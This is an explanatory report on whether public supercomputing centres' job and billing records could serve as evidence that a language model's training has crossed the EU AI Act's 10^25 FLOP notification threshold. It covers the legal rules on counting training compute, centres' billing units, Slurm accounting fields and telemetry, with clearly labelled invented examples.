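# Supercomputing centre usage records as evidence that an AI model has reached a training-compute threshold

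## The notification duty and the proposal to use supercomputer records

Supercomputing centres record the machine time each project uses. When a project trains a large language model (a program that learns to predict text and can then write, translate or answer questions) on a public supercomputer, its recorded hours rise from week to week. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to a model once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The question is whether a regulator could tell from these records, early enough to act, that a training run is nearing that figure.

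The Act makes a model's developer report its own compute total. The proposal is appealing because a public centre holds a separate record of at least part of the same work, made for its own bookkeeping before anyone asked about a legal threshold.

### How a training run enters the accounts

Pre-training is the long first stage of making a language model. Developers feed the model text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, so that the prediction improves slightly. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Nearly all of the work consists of multiplications and additions, and the FLOP total is the number of these operations. FLOP/s measures speed, so a chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a thousand seconds performs 10^18 FLOP.

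By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The Italian company Domyn trained Domyn Edge, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 13 trillion tokens using the Italian supercomputer Leonardo, according to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). If every parameter takes part in processing every token, the rule gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3% of the threshold.

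Accelerators, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do this work by carrying out very many such steps in parallel. A node is one server in the supercomputer and usually contains several accelerators. Users submit a batch job, a script that requests a number of nodes for a number of hours, and a scheduling program starts it when enough nodes are free. Most large training runs are too long for one job, so the developers save the state of the model at intervals and the next job resumes from the last saved state.

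If a job holds 500 nodes with four GPUs each for 24 hours, the centre charges the project 12,000 node-hours, or 48,000 GPU-hours. The charge is the same if the job stalls for half the day, and it does not depend on whether the job trained the final model or tested an idea that the team later dropped.

### The rule in outline

Article 51(2) of the Act, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51* page, sets the threshold for general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Such a model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Those capabilities put it in the class of models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society on a scale that affects the whole EU market. The European Commission (2025)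 repeats the figure in its guidelines on the Act and adds that it may also designate models on other criteria. The next section discusses which computation counts towards the cumulative amount.

The European Commission's official online text of *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that it will. It can be hard to establish when a provider knew this. The notification must include the information that demonstrates that the condition is met. Meeting the condition creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the provider can try to rebut by arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents none, but it must still notify the Commission.

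All of these duties apply to the provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines the provider as the entity that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A centre that only supplies machine time is therefore not the provider. Articles 51 and 52 do not require a computing centre to count FLOP, watch for the threshold or report a customer.

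Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model on its own initiative if it "becomes aware" of a model with systemic risk of which it has not been notified. The article does not restrict how the Commission becomes aware. The Commission could therefore use usage records as a reason to ask a provider why it has not notified, or to check the figure in a notification that has arrived.

Releasing a model as open source does not remove the duty to notify. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary documentation requirements, but the European Commission explains that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. This matters for public machines because the EU has made openness a condition of its largest award of computing time to a language-model project. The exception for research may matter more. The Act's definition of a general-purpose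 model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and research groups at public centres train many models that they never release. A large total in a centre's usage records therefore does not by itself show that anyone had to notify the Commission.

The obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note from November, confirms that the power to fine providers is in force. Under a separate Commission implementing regulation, a provider receives preliminary findings and can answer them in writing before any fine.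 Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026.

### Whether the threshold has moved

Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when the state of the art makes that necessary. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), which relied on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated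 regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold in the coming months. No news of a delegated act seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change the notification duty. The text reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains no amendments between Article 50 and Article 56, and the Commission's consolidated version of Article 52, which incorporates the omnibus, also shows no change. The threshold is therefore still 10^25 floating-point operations, and providers still have two weeks to notify the Commission. A higher threshold would weaken the practical case for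 using supercomputer records, because fewer training runs on public machines would come near it.

### Public centres and the models on them

Some of the relevant public centres host machines of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries fund supercomputers together. These machines include JUPITER in Germany, LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. Others are national centres, such as the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, where a Swiss team trained the open model Apertus. Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market. The notification duty would therefore cover such a model trained in Lugano, but EU bodies would have less authority over the centre that kept the records.

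JUPITER shows how large these machines have become. Gauss-Allianz, an association of German computing centres, lists it on its *Forschungszentrum Jülich (FZJ)* page with 6,000 nodes, 24,000 Nvidia GPUs and a peak performance of 9.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At that rate, the whole machine would need about four months to perform 10^25 operations. This is only a rough estimate, because AI training uses shorter number formats, in which the same chips have a much higher peak, and because no job reaches the peak for long.

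No single project gets the whole machine for months. Researchers and companies typically apply for time by describing the planned work, and reviewers compare the applications. Successful applicants receive an allocation, which is a budget of node-hours or GPU-hours to use within a set period. Companies can also win time in competitions. AI-BOOST's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, an EU-funded contest for small companies, offered each winner 2 million GPU-hours on LUMI or Leonardo to use within 12 months, equal to about 230 GPUs running continuously for a year. In return, each winner had to train a model of at least 30 billion parameters, according to *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced* on CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

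On 13 February 2026 the Commission and EuroHPC opened a much larger successor contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) describes it as a competition to train one model with a capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters. The winner receives up to 2.5% of all EuroHPC computing capacity for a year, which the EuroHPC JU (2026) presents as a way to ensure that developers can train frontier systems within Europe. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* lists conditions that include a private company as leader, open weights (anyone can download the model's parameters) and full alignment with the AI Act.

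The European Commission announced on 19 June that the award went to EUROPA, a consortium led by Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Two institutes of the German research organisation Fraunhofer are partners. According to 葉, the consortium plans to release an open-source model in 2027, with about 500 billion parameters and covering all 24 official EU languages. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two earlier Domyn models, with 355 billion and 263 billion parameters.

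EUROPA is the clearest case in late 2026 of a publicly supported model that could come near the threshold, but its announced size of 500 billion parameters is not enough to determine whether it will cross it. If the consortium trains it on 13 trillion tokens, as Domyn did with its small model, and all the parameters are active for every token, the rule of thumb gives a total of about 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly four times the threshold. But the organisers encourage a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are active for any one token and the inactive ones add almost nothing to the count. With a tenth of the parameters active, the total would be 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

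The EuroHPC accounts also might not cover all of EUROPA's training. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* (2026) reports that Domyn can draw on its own cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would supply about 50 million chip-hours in a year. The EuroHPC share is hard to state exactly, but 2.5% of JUPITER alone would be about 5 million. EuroHPC has other machines, so the real grant could be well above that, and chip-hours on different hardware are not equivalent. Even so, Domyn's cluster could plausibly supply more of the training compute than the public machines.

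Other public projects are under way. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* describes open models for European languages, and the project's team was still presenting the work in September 2026.

### The proposal as six premises

The proposal combines parts that already exist separately. Article 52 creates the duty to notify and lets the Commission designate a model that nobody has notified. The centres' usage records provide the data, and engineers planning training runs already use the arithmetic that converts hours into operations. The combination works as evidence only if six conditions hold.

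1. The records exist and are reliable. For every project, the centre stores which hardware its jobs held and for how long, and a user cannot easily change the entries afterwards.

2. The hours convert into FLOP. An accelerator-hour is reserved time, so the conversion also needs the chip's peak performance and the share of that peak which the job delivered. An error of a factor of two hardly matters for a model at 3% of the threshold. At 60% it decides the result.

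3. The hours belong to one model. A project account may hold failed runs, experiments and several models of different sizes, while part of the final model's training may have taken place on another machine altogether.

4. The threshold shows up in time. A provider may know from its own plans that it will cross the line long before the hours have accumulated, and the two weeks can start then. An allocation exists before the run begins, which could make it a better early signal than the hours used, but it is only a budget.

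5. The records can lawfully reach the AI Office. Someone must have the right to hand them over or the power to demand them, and a centre may owe its users confidentiality.

6. The keeper of the records is independent of the provider, and ideally of the regulator too. EUROPA is an awkward case here. The Commission chose the consortium, a joint undertaking in which the Commission takes part grants the machine time, and the Commission's own AI Office supervises the provider.

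## What the AI Act counts as training compute

Article 51(2) refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training but does not define it. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, comes closest to defining it. Under that recital, the total includes computation from every activity meant to make the model more capable before its deployment. Its examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties of their own.

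Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains what counts as training compute. As a general rule, a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission considers a complete list unfeasible because training methods change too quickly, so it gives examples of compute that counts and compute that does not. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

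### A narrow and a broad measure

For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, which in practice means the training passes. The Commission uses this narrow measure to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The indicative threshold is 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions.

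Cumulative training compute, the broad measure, applies to models with systemic risk and to any model whose provider is checking whether it belongs in that class. Suppose a provider uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for parameter updates and another 2 × 10^24 for generating private training text with an existing model. The broad measure counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25, so the provider must notify, whereas the narrow measure gives 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. A regulator reading a centre's usage records would therefore have to look at some jobs that did not train a model.

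### What a provider must count

Pre-training usually takes the most compute. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data, for example to make a model follow instructions, and its share of the compute varies a great deal. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimates that one fine-tuning stage of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the pre-training total. It also estimates that training after pre-training took about 20% of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

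Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. If it is not publicly accessible, the provider must count the computation used to generate it (the generating model's forward passes), including for samples it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count because the provider needed them to find those 10.

Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. According to Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. AlphaGo Zero is not a general-purpose model, but language models can also learn from their own output, and the same imbalance could arise.

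A provider may also build a model from existing parameters, or weights, by averaging or merging those of several models or by training an older model further. It must add the compute used to produce those weights to its total. If a team downloads an open model and continues training it on a public supercomputer, the total includes compute used elsewhere, which the centre's records don't show.

Training after release can also count. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as development of the same model, and expects the provider to monitor the model's training compute throughout its life. This is in some tension with recital 111, which mentions only activities before deployment. A cautious provider would include the compute used for later training in the total.

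### What a provider may leave out

The Commission lists several kinds of compute that a provider "need not" include. This wording lets a provider include them anyway, though it may then have to notify sooner.

The list of excluded compute includes evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, because these are diagnostic and do not make the model more capable. Exploratory research may well lead to a better model, but it is excluded because it does so only through what the researchers learn from it. The Commission treats failed experiments in synthetic data generation in the same way, provided the results are discarded.

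The compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is also exempt, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A provider that collects text from the internet can hardly tell which pages a model wrote or how much compute was used to write them.

The guidelines give no reasons for the remaining exclusions. One covers the training of parent models in distillation, a method in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Another covers the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model, which scores answers so that the main model can learn to produce better ones. Erben and colleagues offer the plausible reason that nobody can reliably work out how much of an auxiliary model's training compute contributes to the main model's capabilities. Providers often cannot obtain the compute figures either. For example, one public dataset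 of preferred and rejected answers drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute.

The last item is the recomputation of activations, the intermediate values that a model produces as it processes text. Training software needs them again when it adjusts the parameters, but they take up a lot of memory, so it often deletes some and recalculates them later. The extra arithmetic occupies the chip, but it repeats operations already counted and leaves the trained model essentially unchanged. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, about two of them in the forward pass, so recomputing every activation raises the total to eight. Up to a quarter of the arithmetic in such a run would then be exempt.

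### Number formats

Halving the bits in a number format reduces its precision but roughly doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

The outside experts recommended the same rule. Erben and colleagues argue that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers and the same number of operations, so counting low-precision operations for less would make the total a worse guide to capability. But under this rule, if a project switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training and its chips run at the same share of their peak speed, the same GPU-hours yield about twice the FLOP. Two projects billed for the same GPU-hours could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

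### Modifying another party's model

Many projects on public machines start from a model that someone else released. Under the European Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

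If the original model has systemic risk and the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original's training, the Commission presumes that the new model has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission. For an original trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over 4 × 10^24 FLOP of further training is enough, so a modifier may have to notify when its own usage is only about 40% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. For an original trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a modification of 9 × 10^24 FLOP creates no such duty, because it is only 30% of the original's compute.

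It is less clear who must notify the Commission when the original model is below the threshold. Suppose a team takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24. The addition is more than one third of the original compute, so the team is the provider of the new model, and under the rule on existing weights the model's total is 1.1 × 10^25. If the team had added only 2.5 × 10^24, the total would still be above the threshold, at 1.05 × 10^25, but the team would not count as the provider under the one-third criterion. The original developer did not do the extra training, so it is hard to see who would have to notify the Commission of that model. This gap may matter little for now, because the Commission expects few modifications to reach one third at present.

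### Where the Commission departed from its experts

Four experts from a pool that advised the Commission between September 2024 and June 2025 wrote the JRC study. It gives their own opinion, not the Commission's.

Erben and colleagues proposed counting a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to the model and depend on its current state. Generating AlphaGo Zero's games against itself meets the second criterion, because the games are useful mainly for training the version of the program that played them. Generating an ordinary synthetic dataset meets neither, because anyone could train another model on the data.

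The Commission's measure is therefore broader than the experts' test. The experts would have excluded all reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledged that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as counting. The Commission followed the recital for private data and exempted only public data. This seems the better reading of the law, although a provider that generates its own data may have a higher total than a competitor that downloads a public dataset of the same quality.

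The experts and the Commission also differ on how to count the compute behind existing weights. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model, the experts would by default count only the largest contribution, 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule adds all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. The experts argued that combining models mostly reuses capabilities the parts already have. They admitted that a developer could exploit their rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule closes that loophole but probably overstates how capable some combined models are.

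The experts would count the training of an auxiliary model when it and the main model improve each other during training, but the Commission's guidelines exempt the training of auxiliary models without making this exception.

The experts also proposed letting providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the training compute. The guidelines do not include this allowance, but they accept estimates within a 30% margin. The experts wanted providers to estimate the total from both the hardware and the model's architecture, but the Commission lets them choose one method. The experts also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

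### An invented project account

Suppose a public centre bills a project 10 million GPU-hours for developing a language model. The entries below are invented. For simplicity, every GPU-hour represents the same number of operations, though this varies in real jobs.

| Entry | GPU-hours billed | GPU-hours counted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling tests on small models, to choose a design | 1,400,000 | 0 | Exploratory research |
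| Start of the main run, up to a crash | 700,000 | 600,000 | The last saved state preserves 600,000 hours of work; no rule covers the rest |
| Main run, resumed from the saved state | 5,400,000 | 5,400,000 | Pre-training |
| Private synthetic data, with one sample in ten kept | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Discarded samples count |
| Training a reward model | 300,000 | 0 | Auxiliary model |
| Fine-tuning | 700,000 | 700,000 | Further training of the model |
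| Evaluation and red-teaming | 490,000 | 0 | Diagnostic work |
| Merging with a second model | 10,000 | 10,000 | Changes the final weights |
| **Total** | **10,000,000** | **7,710,000** | |

The counted total is 77% of the bill. Under the narrow measure, which also leaves out the synthetic data, the total would be about 67%, and applying the experts' two questions would give much the same result. If the full bill corresponds to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the counted part is about 9.3 × 10^24, so a regulator that relied on the bill would wrongly conclude that the project had crossed the threshold.

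The merge can reverse this. It used only 10,000 of the project's GPU-hours, but the provider must also count the compute that produced the second model. If the team trained that model separately on another machine, using 3 million GPU-hours on the same kind of GPU, the counted total rises to 10.7 million GPU-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above both the threshold and the compute the centre billed.

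Several entries are hard to classify. The guidelines have no rule for work lost in a crash. The lost 100,000 GPU-hours updated parameters, but those updates are not in the final model and did not contribute to its capabilities, so the general rule suggests excluding the hours. Erben and colleagues would also count only the final training run. It is harder to classify a flawed run that the team abandons after several weeks and restarts from the beginning. The team may have learned from it, as it would from exempt research, but a full-scale attempt to train the product is not obviously exploratory.

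The synthetic data entry depends on how the provider describes the work. The provider must count the compute used for rejected samples but may leave out a failed experiment whose results it discarded. If half of the million GPU-hours went to generating a batch of mathematics problems that the team scrapped entirely, the provider could call that batch a failed experiment and remove 500,000 hours from the total. It could perhaps remove the whole entry by publishing the dataset, since the guidelines do not specify when the data must become public.

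Fine-tuning with a reward model raises a similar problem. Training the reward model is exempt, but the guidelines do not mention the compute used to run it to score the main model's answers. That compute probably counts, because the scores directly shape the parameter updates. Evaluation may not always be exempt either. The exemption covers "purely diagnostic" processes, and a team that evaluates twenty saved versions to release the best one is arguably using evaluation to improve the product.

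Recomputed activations have no separate entry because they are part of the main run. If the software recomputed all of them during the 6 million counted GPU-hours of pre-training, about 1.5 million of those hours repeated earlier calculations, and excluding them lowers the total for this account to about 6.2 million.

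## What a supercomputing centre records

A public supercomputer's usage records come mainly from its scheduling program. Many centres use Slurm, an open-source scheduler that SchedMD maintains. On HoreKa 2, a supercomputer at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), users have direct access only to the login nodes and must go through Slurm to reach the compute nodes, according to KIT's *Batch system*. Under such a rule, a project cannot train a model on the machine without submitting jobs to Slurm, which records each job if the centre has turned on accounting.

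### From submission to bill

Suppose a user submits a job and requests 600 nodes for up to 24 hours. Slurm records when the user submitted the job, when it started, and when and how it ended.

Users and staff can read these entries with the sacct command. Its manual, SchedMD's *sacct*, lists more than a hundred fields, many of them about processor time, memory and disk traffic. Estimating training compute requires only a few of them. The values below are invented.

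| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Account | lm-project-07 | Project that the job ran under |
| User | user0412 | Person who submitted the job |
| JobID | 4418205 | Number of the job |
| JobName | stage2_b | Label chosen by the user |
| AllocTRES | node=600, gres/gpu=2400 | Hardware allocated |
| Timelimit | 24:00:00 | Longest time the job could run |
| Start | 3 March 2026, 08:00 | Start of the job |
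| End | 4 March 2026, 01:30 | End of the job |
| Elapsed | 17:30:00 | Time between start and end |
| State | NODE_FAIL | A node broke down and ended the job |

The job held 600 nodes for 17.5 hours, or 10,500 node-hours. At four GPUs per node, that is 42,000 GPU-hours. The 24-hour limit does not affect the total. Slurm records the GPU count only if the centre has set it up to track GPUs. If jobs always take whole nodes, an auditor can instead multiply the node count by the number of GPUs per node.

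Other common job states are COMPLETED, FAILED, CANCELLED and TIMEOUT. A timeout does not necessarily mean that something went wrong, because a large training run normally spans many jobs.

Slurm also stores a separate entry for each step of a job, that is, each program the job launches. In an example from *Accounting Core-h*, published by Göttingen's computing centre GWDG, one job produces four lines, each showing the same two nodes for about 12 hours. Only the line for the whole job determines the charge. Adding up all four would count the hardware four times.

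The Göttingen documentation confirms that a project is charged for allocated GPUs even while they are idle. *Slurm* (2024), a set of training notes for LUMI, points out that users who work interactively, typing commands while they hold the hardware, are also charged for the time they spend thinking.

### Charging units

Centres bill from these job entries, but in different units. LUMI's *Billing policy* defines a GPU-hour as one hour's use of a full AMD MI250X module. Each GPU node has four modules, so a node-hour is four GPU-hours. Most software treats the two chips in each module as separate GPUs, so a developer who counts eight GPUs per node will report twice as many GPU-hours as LUMI bills for the same job.

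Leonardo charges for GPU nodes in CPU-hours. CINECA's *Introduction HPC Resources*, from the consortium that runs the machine, gives the formula

B = T × N × R × C

where T is the time the job ran, N the number of nodes, C the number of processor cores in a node (32 on Leonardo's GPU nodes) and R the share of each node that the job reserved. The centre works out that share separately for processor cores, GPUs and memory, and takes the largest. In its example, a user requests one node for three hours with all four GPUs but only four of the 32 cores, and the job ends after two hours. R is 1 because the job holds every GPU, so the bill is 2 × 1 × 1 × 32 = 64 CPU-hours. Since the job held four GPUs for two hours, one GPU-hour costs eight CPU-hours.

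JUPITER has two relevant units, since both EuroHPC and the German host distribute time on it. EuroHPC JU describes the time it offers in node-hours. *Jupiter State Of Matters* (von St. Vieth, 2025) describes each node as having four Nvidia Grace-Hopper chips. Each chip combines a 72-core processor with a GPU, so a node-hour is four GPU-hours. Nodes of Alps, the Swiss machine on which the Apertus team trained its model, also have four of these chips.

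A grant's size can be misread if the unit is missing. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation from the Czech national supercomputing centre, lists 527,040 as JUPITER's total resources for applicants, with a maximum of 220,000. These are almost certainly node-hours, because 527,040 is exactly 1% of what 6,000 nodes supply in a 366-day year. At four GPUs per node, the maximum would be 880,000 GPU-hours.

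German university centres, many of which belong to the national high-performance computing alliance NHR, traditionally charged for GPU nodes in core-hours but are now switching to GPU-hours. NHR's *HPC Access* counts GPU-hours separately and gives about 500,000 a year as a guideline for large projects. PC2's *Call for Proposals for NHR-Large Projects*, from the centre in Paderborn, also sets its limits for GPU projects in GPU-hours.

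RWTH Aachen has switched to GPU-hours in stages. Applicants have had to request GPU time in GPU-hours since October 2024 (Cramer, *Application for Computing Time*, 2024). In June 2026, the centre announced that users would also see their GPU quotas in GPU-hours, after it had converted past usage at its old ratio of 24 core-hours per GPU-hour (RWTH Aachen, *IT Center Changes*, 2026). The university bills GPUs and processors separately, according to its current documentation (RWTH Aachen, *Introduction to computing time*).

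Göttingen still uses core-hours for most projects. It charges 150 core-hours for one GPU-hour on Grete, its GPU cluster. It shows balances in core-hours even for projects in KISSKI, a programme whose budgets are in GPU-hours.

A large number on a bill therefore means little without the centre's conversion rate. The table shows how many GPU-hours one million billed units represent when GPUs determine the charge. The figure for Karolina, a Czech machine with eight GPUs per node, is calculated from IT4Innovations' published accounting formula.

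| Machine | Billing unit | GPU-hours in 1 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Karolina | Node-hour | 8,000,000 |
| JUPITER, EuroHPC share | Node-hour | 4,000,000 |
| LUMI | GPU-hour | 1,000,000 |
| Leonardo | CPU-hour | 125,000 |
| Aachen, before the switch | Core-hour | about 42,000 |
| Göttingen, Grete cluster | Core-hour | about 6,700 |

Even with the right rate, the bill can overstate the number of GPUs a job held. If a job on one of LUMI's shared partitions reserves half a GPU module and 128 GB of memory for 24 hours, LUMI bills 24 GPU-hours, although the job held only 12 GPU-hours of accelerator time. On Leonardo, a job that reserves one GPU and all the memory in a node is billed for the whole node. In Göttingen, a ten-hour job with two GPUs is billed 3,000 core-hours on a shared partition and 6,000 on one that assigns only whole nodes.

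These billing differences probably matter little for the main run of a large model, which would normally use every GPU in the nodes it reserves. They matter more for small experiments and data preparation. An auditor can avoid the problem by taking the allocated GPUs and elapsed time from Slurm's job entries instead of converting the bill back into GPU-hours.

### Jülich's conversion into EFLOP

The Jülich Supercomputing Centre, which hosts JUPITER, goes further than these centres by also measuring grants in operations. Its machines consist of modules with very different hardware, so adding up core-hours across them makes little sense. The centre's *Apply for computing time* describes how each request is converted into EFLOP (10^18 floating-point operations). Applicants can enter their needs in millions of core-hours or in EFLOP, and the online form converts between the two. A project's total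 is the sum of the EFLOP requested on all modules.

The EFLOP figure in a Jülich application is calculated from the hours requested and the theoretical peak performance of each module. It is therefore the number of operations the hardware could perform in those hours, not the number a job will perform. Jülich describes it as the amount available to an approved project per year. Although the AI Act's threshold can be expressed in the same unit, as 10 million EFLOP, the two figures are not directly comparable.

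The centre grants, allocates and accounts for time only in core-hours, apart from hours on a quantum machine. The EFLOP total in the project's application therefore has no matching count of operations in the record of what the project later used.

The page also does not specify which number format the peak refers to. *Building JUPITER* (Herten, Badwaik and Bode, 2025) gives JUPITER's speed as 1 EFLOP/s on HPL, a standard benchmark that solves equations with 64-bit numbers, and as more than 40 EFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs, so one million GPU-hours at the benchmark speed comes to about 150,000 EFLOP, or 1.5% of the threshold. At the 8-bit speed, the same GPU-hours come to 6 million EFLOP, or 60% of the threshold. Supercomputing centres have traditionally quoted 64-bit peaks, and if Jülich does so here, its figure would be far too low for a language model.

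HPCwire's *Jülich Supercomputing Centre Announces Calls for Computing Time Applications*, which predates JUPITER, already describes the conversion, so Jülich did not invent it for AI. The application page dates from May 2024, more than a year before JUPITER's inauguration, and the centre may since have changed its procedure. The page still shows that a centre can put a FLOP figure on an application form with very little effort. To make the figure useful for the AI Act, the form would need to ask which number format the training will use and what share of peak performance the applicant expects to reach.

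### Telemetry and the two meanings of utilisation

Slurm's allocation data show which hardware a job was given and for how long, and telemetry can show how hard that hardware worked. Sensors and counters in the chips measure activity, memory traffic, temperature and power draw, and monitoring software collects the readings every few seconds or minutes. XDMoD, an open-source tool developed at the University at Buffalo, combines such readings with a scheduler's job records so that staff can look for jobs that waste their allocation. Jülich Supercomputing Centre's *Using systems* links to job reports for several of its older machines. Centres collect telemetry to help users and find faults, and it can be much less complete than their billing records.

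The best-known reading is "GPU utilisation", which Nvidia's standard monitoring command displays. It gives the share of time during which at least one program was running on the chip, however little of the chip that program used. Each GPU in JUPITER has 132 processing blocks, according to von St. Vieth. A program that kept one block constantly busy would produce a reading of 100% while using less than 1% of the blocks.

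To estimate training compute, utilisation must be measured as the share of peak FLOP/s that the job delivered. This is usually much lower than the share of time the chips were busy, because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for other chips. A hypothetical project that used 5 million GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s would have performed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at full peak. If the chips were busy 98% of the time but delivered 35% of peak, the project performed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold. An official who used the 98% figure would calculate almost 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the provider had failed to notify.

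Nvidia's data-centre tools offer more informative counters, including the share of time that the chip's tensor cores are active. Tensor cores are the circuits that perform most of the matrix multiplications in training. This measure is closer to the share of peak performance, but it tracks activity rather than completed operations, and the speed of an active tensor core depends on the number format.

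Energy is a cruder measure but harder to misread. Slurm can record the energy a job consumed, in joules. SchedMD warns that this value reflects the job's real consumption only if the job had exclusive use of its nodes, because jobs on the same node share its power supply. Large training runs normally have exclusive use of their nodes.

If the nodes in the invented 600-node job drew 2.4 kilowatts each on average, they would have used about 25,000 kilowatt-hours over 17.5 hours. If the job had stalled at the start and the nodes had sat idle at 0.8 kilowatts, the total would have been about 8,400. Energy data can therefore show long periods when a project held hardware without using it. They cannot give a precise FLOP total, because moving data also takes a lot of power, and a physics simulation can draw as much as training a language model.

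An auditor should also be wary of zeros, which may mean missing data rather than no usage. Slurm gets much of its performance data from the operating system, and sacct shows 0 for any value the system does not report. It also shows 0 for every utilisation statistic if the auditor requests only job totals and leaves out the steps.

### Reliability of the records

An ordinary user has little opportunity to falsify a Slurm record. The user chooses the job's name and may be able to choose which of several projects to charge, but Slurm itself records the start time, the end time and the hardware allocated. SchedMD identifies a few fields that people can modify afterwards, such as the comment and an exit code derived from the job's steps, but describes no way to change the times or the allocation.

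An administrator at the centre with full control of the underlying database, however, could presumably change any entry, and by default only the system's administrator can open the alternative log file. The records are therefore good evidence against a provider that does not run the machine, but much weaker if the operator and the provider are the same organisation or work closely together.

Accurate records can still lead an auditor to undercount a job's compute. When a node fails, Slurm can put the job back in the queue and run it again under the same job number. By default, sacct shows only the most recent record for each number. If Slurm restarted the invented job and it then ran for its full 24 hours, the second attempt would use 57,600 GPU-hours, and a standard query would return only those. The first attempt's 42,000 GPU-hours would appear only if the auditor asked for duplicates,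 so the standard query would miss 42% of the 99,600 GPU-hours used in total.

Reservations can inflate a project's recorded usage. A centre may set aside a block of nodes for one project so that a large run can start on a fixed date. If some of these nodes sit idle, Slurm by default divides the unused time among the users or accounts entitled to the reservation, so the project's usage includes hours in which no job ran.

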